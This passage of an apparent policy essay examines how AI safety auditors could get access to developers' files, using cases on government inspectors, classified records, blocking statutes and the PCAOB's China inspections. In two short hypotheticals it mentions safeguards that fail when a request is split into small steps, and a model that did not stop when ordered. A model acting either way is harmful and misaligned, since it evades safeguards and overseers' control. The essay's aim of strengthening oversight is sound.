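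A president can also remove the official who holds the right of access. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate them, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again. The dismissals did not change the right of access, but an inspector general who may be fired over an unwelcome demand for records has less reason to make one.

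### The energy task force

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Under the U.S. Code section *Availability of information and inspection of records*, agencies must give the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, the information he or she requires about their activities, organisation and finances. The Comptroller General may inspect their records to get it.

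In January 2001, President George W. Bush set up a group under Vice President Dick Cheney to develop a national energy policy. According to Halstead's *Walker v Cheney*, two Democratic congressmen, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, asked the GAO to investigate the group after reports that selected outsiders had attended its meetings. David Walker, the Comptroller General, wanted to know whom the group had met and what it had cost. Cheney replied that Walker had no statutory power to demand this information and that doing so would interfere unconstitutionally with the executive branch.

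The statute sets out what the GAO can do about a refusal:

1. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General sends its head a written demand that states the legal authority and the reason for the inspection.
2. The head of the agency has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and explain why.
3. If the record is still closed, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president, the White House budget director, the attorney general, the agency and Congress.
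4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General can sue in the federal court in Washington. If the court orders the agency to produce the record, it can punish disobedience as contempt.

The president or the budget director can prevent the lawsuit by certifying, within 20 days of the report, that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations and that the record falls into one of two categories exempt from public-records requests. These are roughly internal deliberations and law enforcement files. They must give a complete explanation and cannot delegate the certification. The GAO also cannot sue over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, or records that another statute specifically keeps from it.

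A certificate gives the executive the final decision, but the president or someone close to the president must take responsibility for the secrecy. Nobody issued one for the energy records. Walker sent his demand in July 2001, reported the refusal in August and sued in February 2002, after dropping his request for minutes and notes of the meetings.

On December 9, 2002, Judge Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* without deciding whether Walker was entitled to the records. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has "standing", which requires a personal and concrete injury. Walker had lost nothing personally. Any injury was to Congress, and neither chamber nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorised the lawsuit. CBS News' *Judge Cans GAO Lawsuit Against Veep* quoted Bates as saying that no court had ever granted what Walker was seeking.

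*Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, a critique on a House oversight website, argued that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency has an equally "institutional" interest in enforcing environmental law, yet nobody doubts that the agency can sue polluters. This is a fair criticism of the word "institutional", but judges have long been reluctant to rule on disputes between Congress and the White House, and a suit against a polluter is not a dispute between branches of government.

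The case had taken almost 17 months from the demand letter, and Walker did not regain access. He announced in February 2003 that the GAO would not appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the decision could significantly weaken the GAO's leverage over the executive branch, since a threat to sue means little if courts will not hear the case.

Congress responded in 2017 by amending the statute to authorise the Comptroller General to obtain records "through the bringing of civil actions" and requiring courts to recognise that authorisation. This addresses the objection that Congress had not backed Walker's lawsuit. It may not be enough, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive. The GAO does not appear to have tested the amendment in court. Congress also left in place the executive's power to block a lawsuit.

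### The European Central Bank's files

The European Court of Auditors is the European Union's external auditor. The EU's treaties require public bodies to give it any document necessary for its work. But at the European Central Bank (ECB), it may examine only the "operational efficiency" of the bank's management. The limit helps protect the ECB's independence in setting interest rates, but in 2014 the ECB also began supervising the euro area's largest banks.

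The auditors and the ECB disagreed about how the limit applied to this new job. In their first audit of ECB supervision, published in November 2016, the auditors complained that the ECB had withheld many documents. The ECB argued that they did not need these documents to assess operational efficiency, according to Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight*. The auditors' position seems more convincing, because they would need a weak bank's file to tell whether supervisors noticed its bad loans, even if a schedule showed that the inspection happened on time.

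In practice, the ECB decided the matter itself. The European Commission sided with the auditors in October 2017, according to the law firm Orrick, but the ECB still withheld the files. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, also removed ECB data from the evidence it gave the auditors that year. In January 2018, the auditors reported that the ECB had refused them "important evidence" about how it managed banking crises, according to EUobserver's *ECB withheld information on 'flawed' bank supervision*.

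The treaties gave the auditors a legal option that Walker lacked, which was to sue in the EU's Court of Justice to protect their powers. They tried negotiation and then publicity instead. They sent the ECB a draft agreement in February 2018 and were still waiting for its comments 11 months later, according to Mondaq's *ECA publishes a communication on access to ECB banking supervision documents*. In January 2019, they published a complaint to the European Parliament and asked lawmakers to state explicitly that the auditors could audit the performance of ECB supervision. Their president, Klaus-Heiner Lehne, stressed that they did not want to audit monetary policy, according to Bloomberg News' *EU Auditors Up Ante in Fight With ECB Over Document Access* (2019).

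Seven months later, and almost three years after the first audit report, the two sides reached an agreement. The ECB (2019) announced that the auditors could obtain all the documents they needed to audit its supervision, but would have to read sensitive files on individual banks in a controlled environment at the ECB. This seems to have helped, since in 2023 the auditors published a critical report on how the ECB supervised banks' credit risk, which would have been hard to write without such files.

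Publicity probably contributed to this result, but the auditors also had a treaty right, the Commission's support and a credible threat that lawmakers would change the rules. An AI assessor that publishes a complaint about OpenAI has much less legal and political support. The agreement left the "operational efficiency" limit in the treaties, so the ECB could raise its objection again.

### Overriding other secrecy laws

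An AI statute should give the auditor timely access to a developer's safety files despite any other law, unless that law expressly names the auditor and limits its access. Congress will pass other secrecy laws later, and without this wording, a law whose drafters did not consider AI audits could block the auditor's access by accident.

The statute should also state whether legal privilege limits inspectors' access. Inspectors general complained that some agencies had withheld records under common-law privileges, which come from court decisions rather than statutes. A developer could argue that "any other provision of law" covers only statutes and regulations, not these privileges. Lawmakers can choose to preserve legal privilege, but they shouldn't leave the question for developers to decide.

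This lesson applies well to a federal law on private auditors, but less well to access rights created by state law or contract, because a state law cannot override federal export controls and a contract cannot override any statute. Lawmakers may also hesitate to override privacy laws for a private auditor, who may take information out of the company, whereas an inspector general keeps files inside the government. They could adopt a safeguard used for the GAO, whose staff face the same penalties for leaking a record as the staff of the agency it came from.

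### Giving the auditor standing

A private auditor has an easier case than Walker did, because its dispute with a developer does not set one branch of government against another and courts have long heard claims for breach of contract. But if the auditor relies only on a statute, a federal judge may still ask what concrete harm the refusal caused, even if Congress gave the auditor a right to sue. The statute should therefore require the developer to put the access right in the audit contract, and let the auditor sue for the file as well as for money. It should also let a regulator sue, because a government does not need to show a loss of its own when it enforces the law against a company.

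The GAO's statute also lets it subpoena a private party's records if a law or an agreement entitles it to see them, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A federal department that buys an AI system could therefore insist on a clause giving the GAO access to the developer's incident logs. This could work without a new AI law, but it would not cover developers that do no business with the government, and the GAO would not be free to share everything with a private auditor.

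### Setting deadlines

A statute should set deadlines in days, because the word "timely" leaves room to argue about how long is reasonable. The GAO's 20-day deadlines would suit a demand for board minutes or a safety case. An incident log that a developer keeps in a searchable database should take less time, while millions of monitoring records could be delivered in stages.

Missing a deadline must also have a consequence. Cheney could ignore the GAO's deadline because the next step was a lawsuit, which failed. An AI statute could provide that a developer loses any objection it does not raise, with reasons, before the deadline. The same rule would be too risky for a police force, since a missed deadline might expose an undercover agent. Applying it to a company is safer if the auditor reads hazardous material on the company's premises and the rule preserves the rights of third parties, such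 as users whose conversations appear in the logs.

### Keeping the decision away from the refuser

The Justice Department, the White House and the ECB all had some power to decide whether their own secrecy was justified. Governments defend such arrangements by citing the separation of powers or a central bank's independence. A company has no comparable claim, so a judge or a neutral reviewer can rule on its objections. Lawmakers drafting an AI law have no reason to copy the certificate that can block a GAO lawsuit, at least for files the government has not classified.

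Private auditors lack one advantage that helped the inspectors general, a legislature that controls the refusing body's budget. Pressure from large government customers could partly make up for this lack.

The auditor also needs protection from dismissal. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, whereas a president can dismiss an inspector general and a developer can usually replace its auditor. A statute could give AI auditors terms of several years and require a regulator to approve any early dismissal. The auditor should keep its access until the regulator has ruled. The inspectors general who won their case in 2025 had no such protection and did not get their jobs back.

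## Examining classified safety files

If the government has classified a file, an AI auditor may be unable to read it despite having a statutory right to inspect it, a cooperative developer and a sympathetic judge. Officials classify a record to restrict access to it when they believe its disclosure could harm national security. American officials use three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, depending on how much damage they expect disclosure to cause. People who leak classified records can go to prison.

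A company's "confidential" label is much weaker than government classification. It rests on contracts and trade secret law, a court can override it, and the company can waive it. A developer cannot classify its own incident log, but if the government classifies the log, the developer cannot let an auditor read it.

### How a safety file becomes classified

Under a 2009 executive order, American officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A developer's log about its own commercial model therefore normally stays unclassified, however alarming it is. The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment.

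| Kind of work | Example of a classified file | What an inspector may still be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Results of a secret test of whether a model can attack military networks | The developer's own tests of the same model |
| Nuclear weapons research | A model's correct answer about how a warhead works | The developer's general policy on nuclear questions |
| Military or intelligence use | Logs from a model running on a secret network | Records of how the developer trained the commercial version |
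| A classified contract | Safety tests of a model adapted for a spy agency | Work the developer did before the contract or outside it |

Nuclear information is an exception to the ownership rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes facts about the design of nuclear weapons secret as soon as someone writes them down, even if that person never worked for the government. A developer could accidentally create such a file by asking its model about warheads. It is unclear how far courts would enforce this rule against private work. In 1979, a judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, and no appeals court ruled on it.

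A problem described in a classified file is often recorded elsewhere too. Suppose officials discover in a secret test that a model's safeguards fail when a user splits a request into small steps. The developer may have recorded the same fault months earlier. An inspector should ask for that earlier record, because the government's test did not make it secret. Developers should also store commercial and government records separately, because otherwise a few secret paragraphs can keep a whole file closed.

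### What the public knows about government tests

The government's own test results may become the most important classified files. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

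Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not have the results for its own model to show an auditor. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Neither side has to publish the results or even say that it took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, though Sam Altman chose to reveal that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

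The rules of the programme are secret too. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of its participants (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Some of these details may never have been classified. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, said that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

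In October, the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In its letter, the office withheld all 60 pages it had found, according to an unsigned blog post, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office cited national security, among other grounds, for withholding the seven-page framework, but it withheld a draft executive order only as privileged internal advice, a ground that does not depend on classification. A judge in such a case can privately read the withheld records, even classified ones, though judges usually defer to officials on national security.

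There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Semafor's *View* argues that early knowledge of what a model can do in a cyberattack has strategic value that a government would want to protect. If test questions were published, developers could also train their models on them. But Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that although there might be good reasons to classify the tests, there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". This seems right, because a list of who takes part and who receives the results would not help anyone cheat on a test or attack a network.

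Civilian testers have also become less public about their work. By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provided versions with weaker safeguards or none. The center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government can take part.

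In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November the center, since renamed, had not resumed publishing, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials can therefore keep a test result from the public without classifying it.

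The UK institute said in 2024 that it would publish some results but leave out its detailed methods and anything commercially sensitive or related to national security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both governments' testers access at several stages of a model's development. Kelly reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold newer models, so the UK's files on them will probably have gaps. The dispute also involves a White House request.

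Tests of AI models for nuclear risks are even more secret. Anthropic acknowledges that a private company struggles to judge these risks alone because so much of the relevant information is sensitive. It therefore works with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the US nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency began testing Claude in a top secret environment in April 2024. Anthropic and the agency have also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The classifier's existence is public, but the detailed findings of the tests are not.

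### Why a clearance is not enough

A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, but it does not entitle that person to any particular file. In the United States, the person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning an official has decided that they need specific information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for satellite work cannot browse the NSA's AI tests.

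Private auditors may have trouble meeting the need-to-know rule, because a federal official might not consider a firm that a developer hires to satisfy Illinois law to be performing a governmental function. Congress could solve this by stating in an AI statute that such a firm is performing one.

An auditing firm also needs its own clearance to store classified records, which it can get only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it. Foreign ownership can delay or block approval, and people who are not US citizens generally cannot get a clearance. Apollo, which was founded in London, might therefore struggle to examine an American military deployment.

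### How a cleared auditor would work

Suppose Congress entitles an auditor to examine a model that an American spy agency uses to sort intelligence reports. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Officials vet the auditors, checking their finances, foreign contacts and criminal records. This can take many months, so the firm should start well before it needs the files.
2. The agency approves the readers' need to know. The approval should cover every safety record from the deployment, including those the auditors do not yet know about.
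3. The auditors read in a secure room. They leave their phones outside and use computers with no connection to the internet.
4. An officer checks and stores their notes, which are as secret as the records they describe. The auditors should be able to lock the notes away from the agency they are examining.
5. Cleared technical experts analyse the logs. They need approved software in the room, since nobody can usefully read a million log entries by eye.
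6. The auditors mark the secrecy level of each paragraph of their report. Secret paragraphs go into a classified annex, and the rest form an unclassified summary, which an official checks before publication.

Auditors of classified safety files work under restrictions similar to those on arms inspectors. These restrictions protect secrets reasonably well, but an audit's value to the public depends mostly on its unclassified summary. If a model failed to stop when ordered in nine of 200 trials, the auditors can describe the missions in a classified annex and report in the summary that the model did not reliably stop. They should also be free to say when officials have withheld records.

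### United States v. Reynolds

Sometimes even a judge is not allowed to read the file. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, after an engine caught fire. Nine of the 13 people on board died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew. The Air Force refused on national security grounds but offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors.

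The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents privately. When it refused, he treated its negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three in United States v. Reynolds (1953).

The Court set out the modern rules of the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would harm national security. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether the claim is justified, and should look more closely if the other side badly needs the evidence. But if there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading the evidence, even in private. The widows settled for $170,000 without any judge having read the report.

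The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found it online. Investigators had found that the plane lacked heat shields the Air Force's own orders required, and that the crew had made mistakes. They wrote almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families concluded that the government had used a false claim of secrecy to hide its negligence, and went back to court.

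A federal appeals court rejected the families' fraud claim in 2005. It noted that the report named the electronics squadron involved and described a project that needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. It also thought the Air Force might honestly have wanted to protect information about how the B-29 worked. This is plausible for the early Cold War. But the families had to prove deliberate deception, so their defeat does not show that the report contained important secrets.

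Both readings may be partly right. A few lines might have interested Soviet intelligence, but they hardly justified hiding from the widows that the heat shields were missing. A judge who had read the report could have removed those lines and released the rest.

An AI developer cannot claim the state secrets privilege, but the government can join a lawsuit between other parties to claim it. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had helped arrange the flights that took them to secret interrogations. The government intervened, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. If California sought OpenAI's logs from a military deployment, the federal government could try to intervene and claim the privilege. It would have a much weaker claim over the logs of an ordinary commercial test.

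Congress chose a better rule for criminal trials. Under a 1980 law, a judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with an unclassified summary. If the government blocks disclosure of evidence the defendant needs and offers no fair substitute, the judge can dismiss the charges. The government may therefore lose its case if it keeps the secret, whereas in Reynolds the harm fell mostly on the widows.

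### The Senate's study of CIA detention

In March 2009, the Senate Intelligence Committee began to study how the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had detained and interrogated suspected terrorists after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The committee's staff had clearances, and the CIA agreed to give them the records. But the staff had to read most of the records in a building the CIA leased in northern Virginia, on computers the CIA had set up. The two sides agreed that the staff would have a separate area of the network for their own work.

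The CIA eventually supplied more than six million pages, after contractors had reviewed them. The pages had no index, so the staff had to ask for a search tool. In 2010, the staff noticed that some documents were missing. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later said the CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. According to Feinstein, the CIA first denied this, then blamed its contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied.

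The committee also never received about 9,400 documents that the White House withheld while considering whether to claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice and deliberations secret. The White House never formally claimed it, so the committee had no decision to challenge.

The most bitter dispute was over drafts of the CIA's internal review. Committee staff found the drafts on the network, and Feinstein said the drafts supported some of the committee's findings that the CIA was disputing. The staff took a partial copy back to the Senate without the CIA's permission. The CIA believed the staff should never have had the drafts, and its employees searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff got them.

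The CIA's inspector general concluded in 2014 that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the CIA had searched staff emails. The CIA's director, John Brennan, apologised. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone on either side, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment for the five employees.

Despite these obstacles, the committee finished a report of more than 6,700 pages. It published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after months of argument with the CIA and the White House over redactions. The CIA disputed several conclusions, and the full report remains classified. The reading-room arrangement largely worked, but the readers had influence that an AI auditor would lack, because their committee oversaw the CIA and helped authorise its budget.

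An auditor could still avoid some of the committee's problems. Someone independent of the agency should run the reading room's computers and record every login. A court or other neutral body should also receive a cryptographic fingerprint of each file on the day it arrives, so that the auditor could prove a file had disappeared without secretly removing a copy.

### Canada's review agency and its British counterparts

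Some countries give their overseers a much clearer right to secret files. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, is entitled to timely access to any information a federal department holds, "despite any other Act of Parliament". The right expressly includes legal advice, so a department cannot raise the objection that American agencies used against their inspectors general. The main exception is cabinet confidences, roughly the records of ministers' private deliberations.

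| Body | Right to information | Who can keep a file closed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Anything a federal department holds that relates to a review | The government, for cabinet confidences |
| Canada's committee of parliamentarians on national security | Information related to its reviews, outside several excluded categories | A minister, for certain operational secrets |
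| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance | All documents and information that the commissioner requires | No minister has a general veto, but the commissioner must avoid harming national security |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament | Information it requests from the spy agencies | A minister, for sensitive material on national security grounds |

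Legislators in Canada and Britain have weaker inspection rights than the specialist reviewers, perhaps because governments expect politicians to leak secrets. Lawmakers who want a right to inspect AI safety files that a minister can't block should therefore model it on the rights of the Canadian agency or the British commissioner.

Even the Canadian agency has complained of delays in getting records, and of having to rely on staff at Canada's electronic spy agency to search that agency's systems. If a department under review refuses to provide records, the Canadian agency's main response is to report the refusal. It oversees departments, not companies, so it could read the Canadian military's record of an AI failure but could not demand the developer's separate files. Its members and staff also need government clearances.

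### The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems while they serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. If police start using a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A developer that sells one system to both hospitals and an army must comply with the Act, but the army's own use remains outside it.

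The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers AI systems, but the European Commission's AI Office also regulates the general-purpose models inside them. The Office therefore still regulates a developer that sells a model across Europe, even if the developer supplies the same model to an army. The Office could demand the developer's test results but would have a weak claim to the army's logs.

A fault that first appears in military use and also affects civilian customers would be harder to deal with. The AI Office could ask the developer to describe the fault without the military details. But the Code of Practice allows redactions that national security law requires, and the EU's treaties let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet data, the EU's highest court held that a government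 cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. That ruling might help the Office challenge a very broad claim, though nobody has tested this under the AI Act.

The Act is more practical about certain police and immigration files. When a police or immigration authority develops its own high-risk AI system, the technical documents stay on its premises, but regulators can demand immediate access or a copy. Only staff with the right clearance may read them. Lawmakers could also use this rule for some military systems, since it protects secrets without exempting the whole file from inspection.

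### Can cleared auditors solve the problem?

Giving a few AI auditors security clearance in advance would help when officials want an audit but worry about leaks. It would help much less when they want to avoid the audit, because they can refuse the clearance.

In 2006, the Justice Department's ethics office began to investigate whether the department's lawyers had behaved properly in approving the NSA's wiretapping without warrants. President George W. Bush refused the investigators the clearances they needed for the programme, so the office closed the inquiry. The head of the office pointed out that a large team investigating who had leaked the programme to the press had promptly received the same clearances. The office reopened the inquiry in November 2007, after a new attorney general took office and the investigators got their clearances.

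Courts offer limited protection against such refusals. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board reviewing his dismissal could not second-guess the Navy's decision. Courts can sometimes still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or their own procedures. In December 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked President Trump from revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for government whistleblowers. That ruling came nine months after Trump ordered the revocation, and an audit could easily be over in that time.

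Officials can also influence what a cleared auditor publishes. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review his contract required. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his profits anyway. An auditor who signs a similar agreement might have to wait for approval to publish even unclassified criticism. A statute should therefore limit the review to classified facts and set a short deadline.

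Lawmakers can make cleared auditors harder to block. They could have officials vet a pool of auditors before any dispute begins, and let a judge decide what information each auditor needs to know. The court that oversees American foreign surveillance already appoints outside experts who are eligible for clearances. Officials who want to revoke an auditor's clearance should have to give the judge a security reason specific to that person, and quickly clear a replacement. The files should stay sealed and unchanged in the meantime.

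These rules would make obstruction slower and more visible, but they might not stop a determined president. The Supreme Court said in Egan that the president's authority over national security information comes mainly from the Constitution, so an administration could argue that Congress cannot force it to share secrets with private auditors. That argument would be weaker if the auditor worked for Congress, or if the records were ones that a developer wrote about its commercial models.

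Signatories to the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If a developer has military customers, its auditor should settle in the contract what happens if the auditor cannot get a security clearance or loses one. For example, the auditor could continue to examine the commercial models, disclaim an opinion on the military deployment, and say publicly that the government had kept it from finishing.

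## When a foreign government objects

A government can let a developer use a file freely at home but forbid the developer from giving it to a foreign regulator. If that regulator lawfully demands the file, the developer has to break one country's law to obey the other's.

Laws that forbid such disclosure are called blocking statutes. France passed one in 1968 and widened it in 1980, largely to keep French companies' papers out of American lawsuits. China's are newer and stricter. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. In serious cases, regulators can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and revoke its licence. China's Securities Law, as amended in 2020, bars foreign regulators from collecting evidence directly in China and forbids anyone to send papers about securities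 business out of the country without official consent.

If the US Federal Trade Commission demanded an incident log stored on a server in Hangzhou, China's Data Security Law would probably apply. It is less clear whether the law would apply to a request from a private auditor, which is not a law enforcement agency, but China also restricts exports of data it considers important. A foreign regulator can still obtain the records under either restriction if it gets Chinese officials to approve the transfer.

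### How American courts weigh a foreign ban

The leading American case is Aérospatiale (1987). Two French state-owned companies had built a small plane that crashed in Iowa in 1980, and the injured people sued them. The companies refused to produce some of their records, arguing that the plaintiffs had to use a treaty that sends such requests through the French authorities, and that French law forbade disclosing them any other way.

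The US Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and, by five votes to four, that the plaintiffs did not have to try it first. It also held that a foreign blocking statute does not stop an American judge from ordering a company under the court's jurisdiction to produce evidence. The judge should instead weigh five things:

1. How important the records are to the case
2. How specific the request is
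3. Whether the information originated in the United States
4. Whether the other side could get it another way
5. How much refusal would harm American interests, and how much disclosure would harm the foreign state's

Suppose a judge is deciding whether a Chinese developer with an office in California must produce the Hangzhou log. The request is for one specific log that matters to the case and exists nowhere else, which favours disclosure. But Chinese staff wrote it in China, which favours the developer. The judge must also compare America's interest in safety with China's interest in controlling its data. The Court did not give these five considerations fixed weights, so two sensible judges could easily disagree.

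The developer therefore can't know in advance which law it will have to break. An American judge's ruling does not bind Chinese officials, who may punish the company for obeying it. American judges have usually ordered disclosure, partly because they doubted that the foreign state would prosecute. In the best-known French prosecution, which ended in 2007, a lawyer was fined only €10,000. China's threats are more believable, but American courts have not given way to them either. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean finances.

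A company that tries in good faith to get permission may receive a lighter punishment. In a 1958 case about Swiss bank records, the Supreme Court held that a judge should not have dismissed a company's whole claim over papers that Swiss law stopped it from releasing. The judge could still draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing papers. It is probably sensible for an AI developer to ask Beijing for approval early and keep a record of the request, though the inspector still doesn't get the log.

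### A decade of refused inspections

American officials faced the same problem with Chinese audit papers and eventually overcame it. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Foreign auditors of those companies must also register with it and accept inspection. The inspectors read an auditor's working papers to see whether it checked a company's figures.

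Chinese authorities refused to allow full inspections for more than a decade. They cited national sovereignty and the risk that working papers contained state secrets. That risk is plausible for an oil company or a telecoms network but hard to believe for a chain of coffee shops. Chinese companies kept selling shares in New York, so American investors relied on audits that no American inspector could check.

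The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, first tried to pressure the auditors. In 2011, it subpoenaed Deloitte's Shanghai affiliate for papers about Longtop, a software company suspected of faking its bank balances. The affiliate refused, saying its partners could go to prison if they complied. In December 2012, the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and BDO for refusing to provide papers on nine Chinese companies.

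In January 2014, an administrative judge at the SEC ruled against all five firms. He ordered a six-month ban from SEC work for the four largest and a reprimand for the fifth. He had little sympathy for them, because they had accepted clients listed in America knowing they might be unable to obey American law. The four largest firms appealed, and the ban never took effect. In February 2015, each of them paid $500,000 to settle and agreed to a procedure for supplying papers through the Chinese securities regulator.

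This gave the SEC some documents for specific investigations, but the PCAOB still could not carry out routine inspections. The auditors could pay a fine or lose clients, but they could not change Chinese policy.

### The threat of a trading ban

In April 2020, the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which was listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million in sales. Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which President Trump signed that December. The act threatened the listed companies as well as embarrassing their auditors. If a foreign government's position kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the company's shares. A company could end the ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB could inspect, but a second ban would last at least five years.

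In September 2021, the PCAOB adopted a rule for judging whether it had enough access to inspect foreign audit firms. Under the rule, the board considers whether inspectors can choose which firms and audits to examine, get the documents and people they need in time, and keep and use what they find. On December 16, 2021, the board determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. The finding was about the authorities there, so a firm could not escape it by promising to cooperate.

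The first of the three years was 2021, so bans could begin in early 2024. The Senate had already voted to shorten the limit to two years, which would have allowed bans in 2023. About 200 companies were at risk of losing their American listings, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. When the SEC added the technology company Alibaba to its list of companies at risk in July 2022, Alibaba's shares fell about 11% in a day.

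### The agreement of August 2022

On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’* quotes the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, as promising access "with no loopholes and no exceptions" to papers, staff and other information at any firm her inspectors chose. The Chinese regulator made the agreement sound more restrictive, emphasising that the papers would come through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews.

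The two descriptions were compatible as long as the Chinese officials withheld nothing, and the PCAOB sent inspectors to Hong Kong that September to check whether they did. More than 30 inspectors worked there for about nine weeks. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, according to Caproasia's *United States Accounting Board Secures Full Access to Inspect China Firms* (2022). The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends* relayed a report that they finished ahead of schedule. At the time, that could have meant either good cooperation or an early walkout.

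China cooperated, and on December 15, 2022, the PCAOB reversed its 2021 finding that it could not fully inspect audit firms there. According to *PCAOB Completes First Inspections of China-based Accounting Firms*, inspectors had sole discretion over which firms and audits to examine and could view complete working papers. They could read but not copy a few sensitive items, such as personal data. Two weeks after the reversal, Congress shortened the period of blocked inspections that triggers a trading ban to two years.

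Nicodemus reports in Compliance Week that the inspections also found what the PCAOB called "unacceptable rates" of deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. The eight audits are about 4% of those for the 200 exposed companies, so they are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general. But Chinese officials are unlikely to have chosen these results to show to Americans, which makes it more believable that the inspectors saw genuine files. In November 2023, the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million, partly because staff at two of them had shared answers to training tests.

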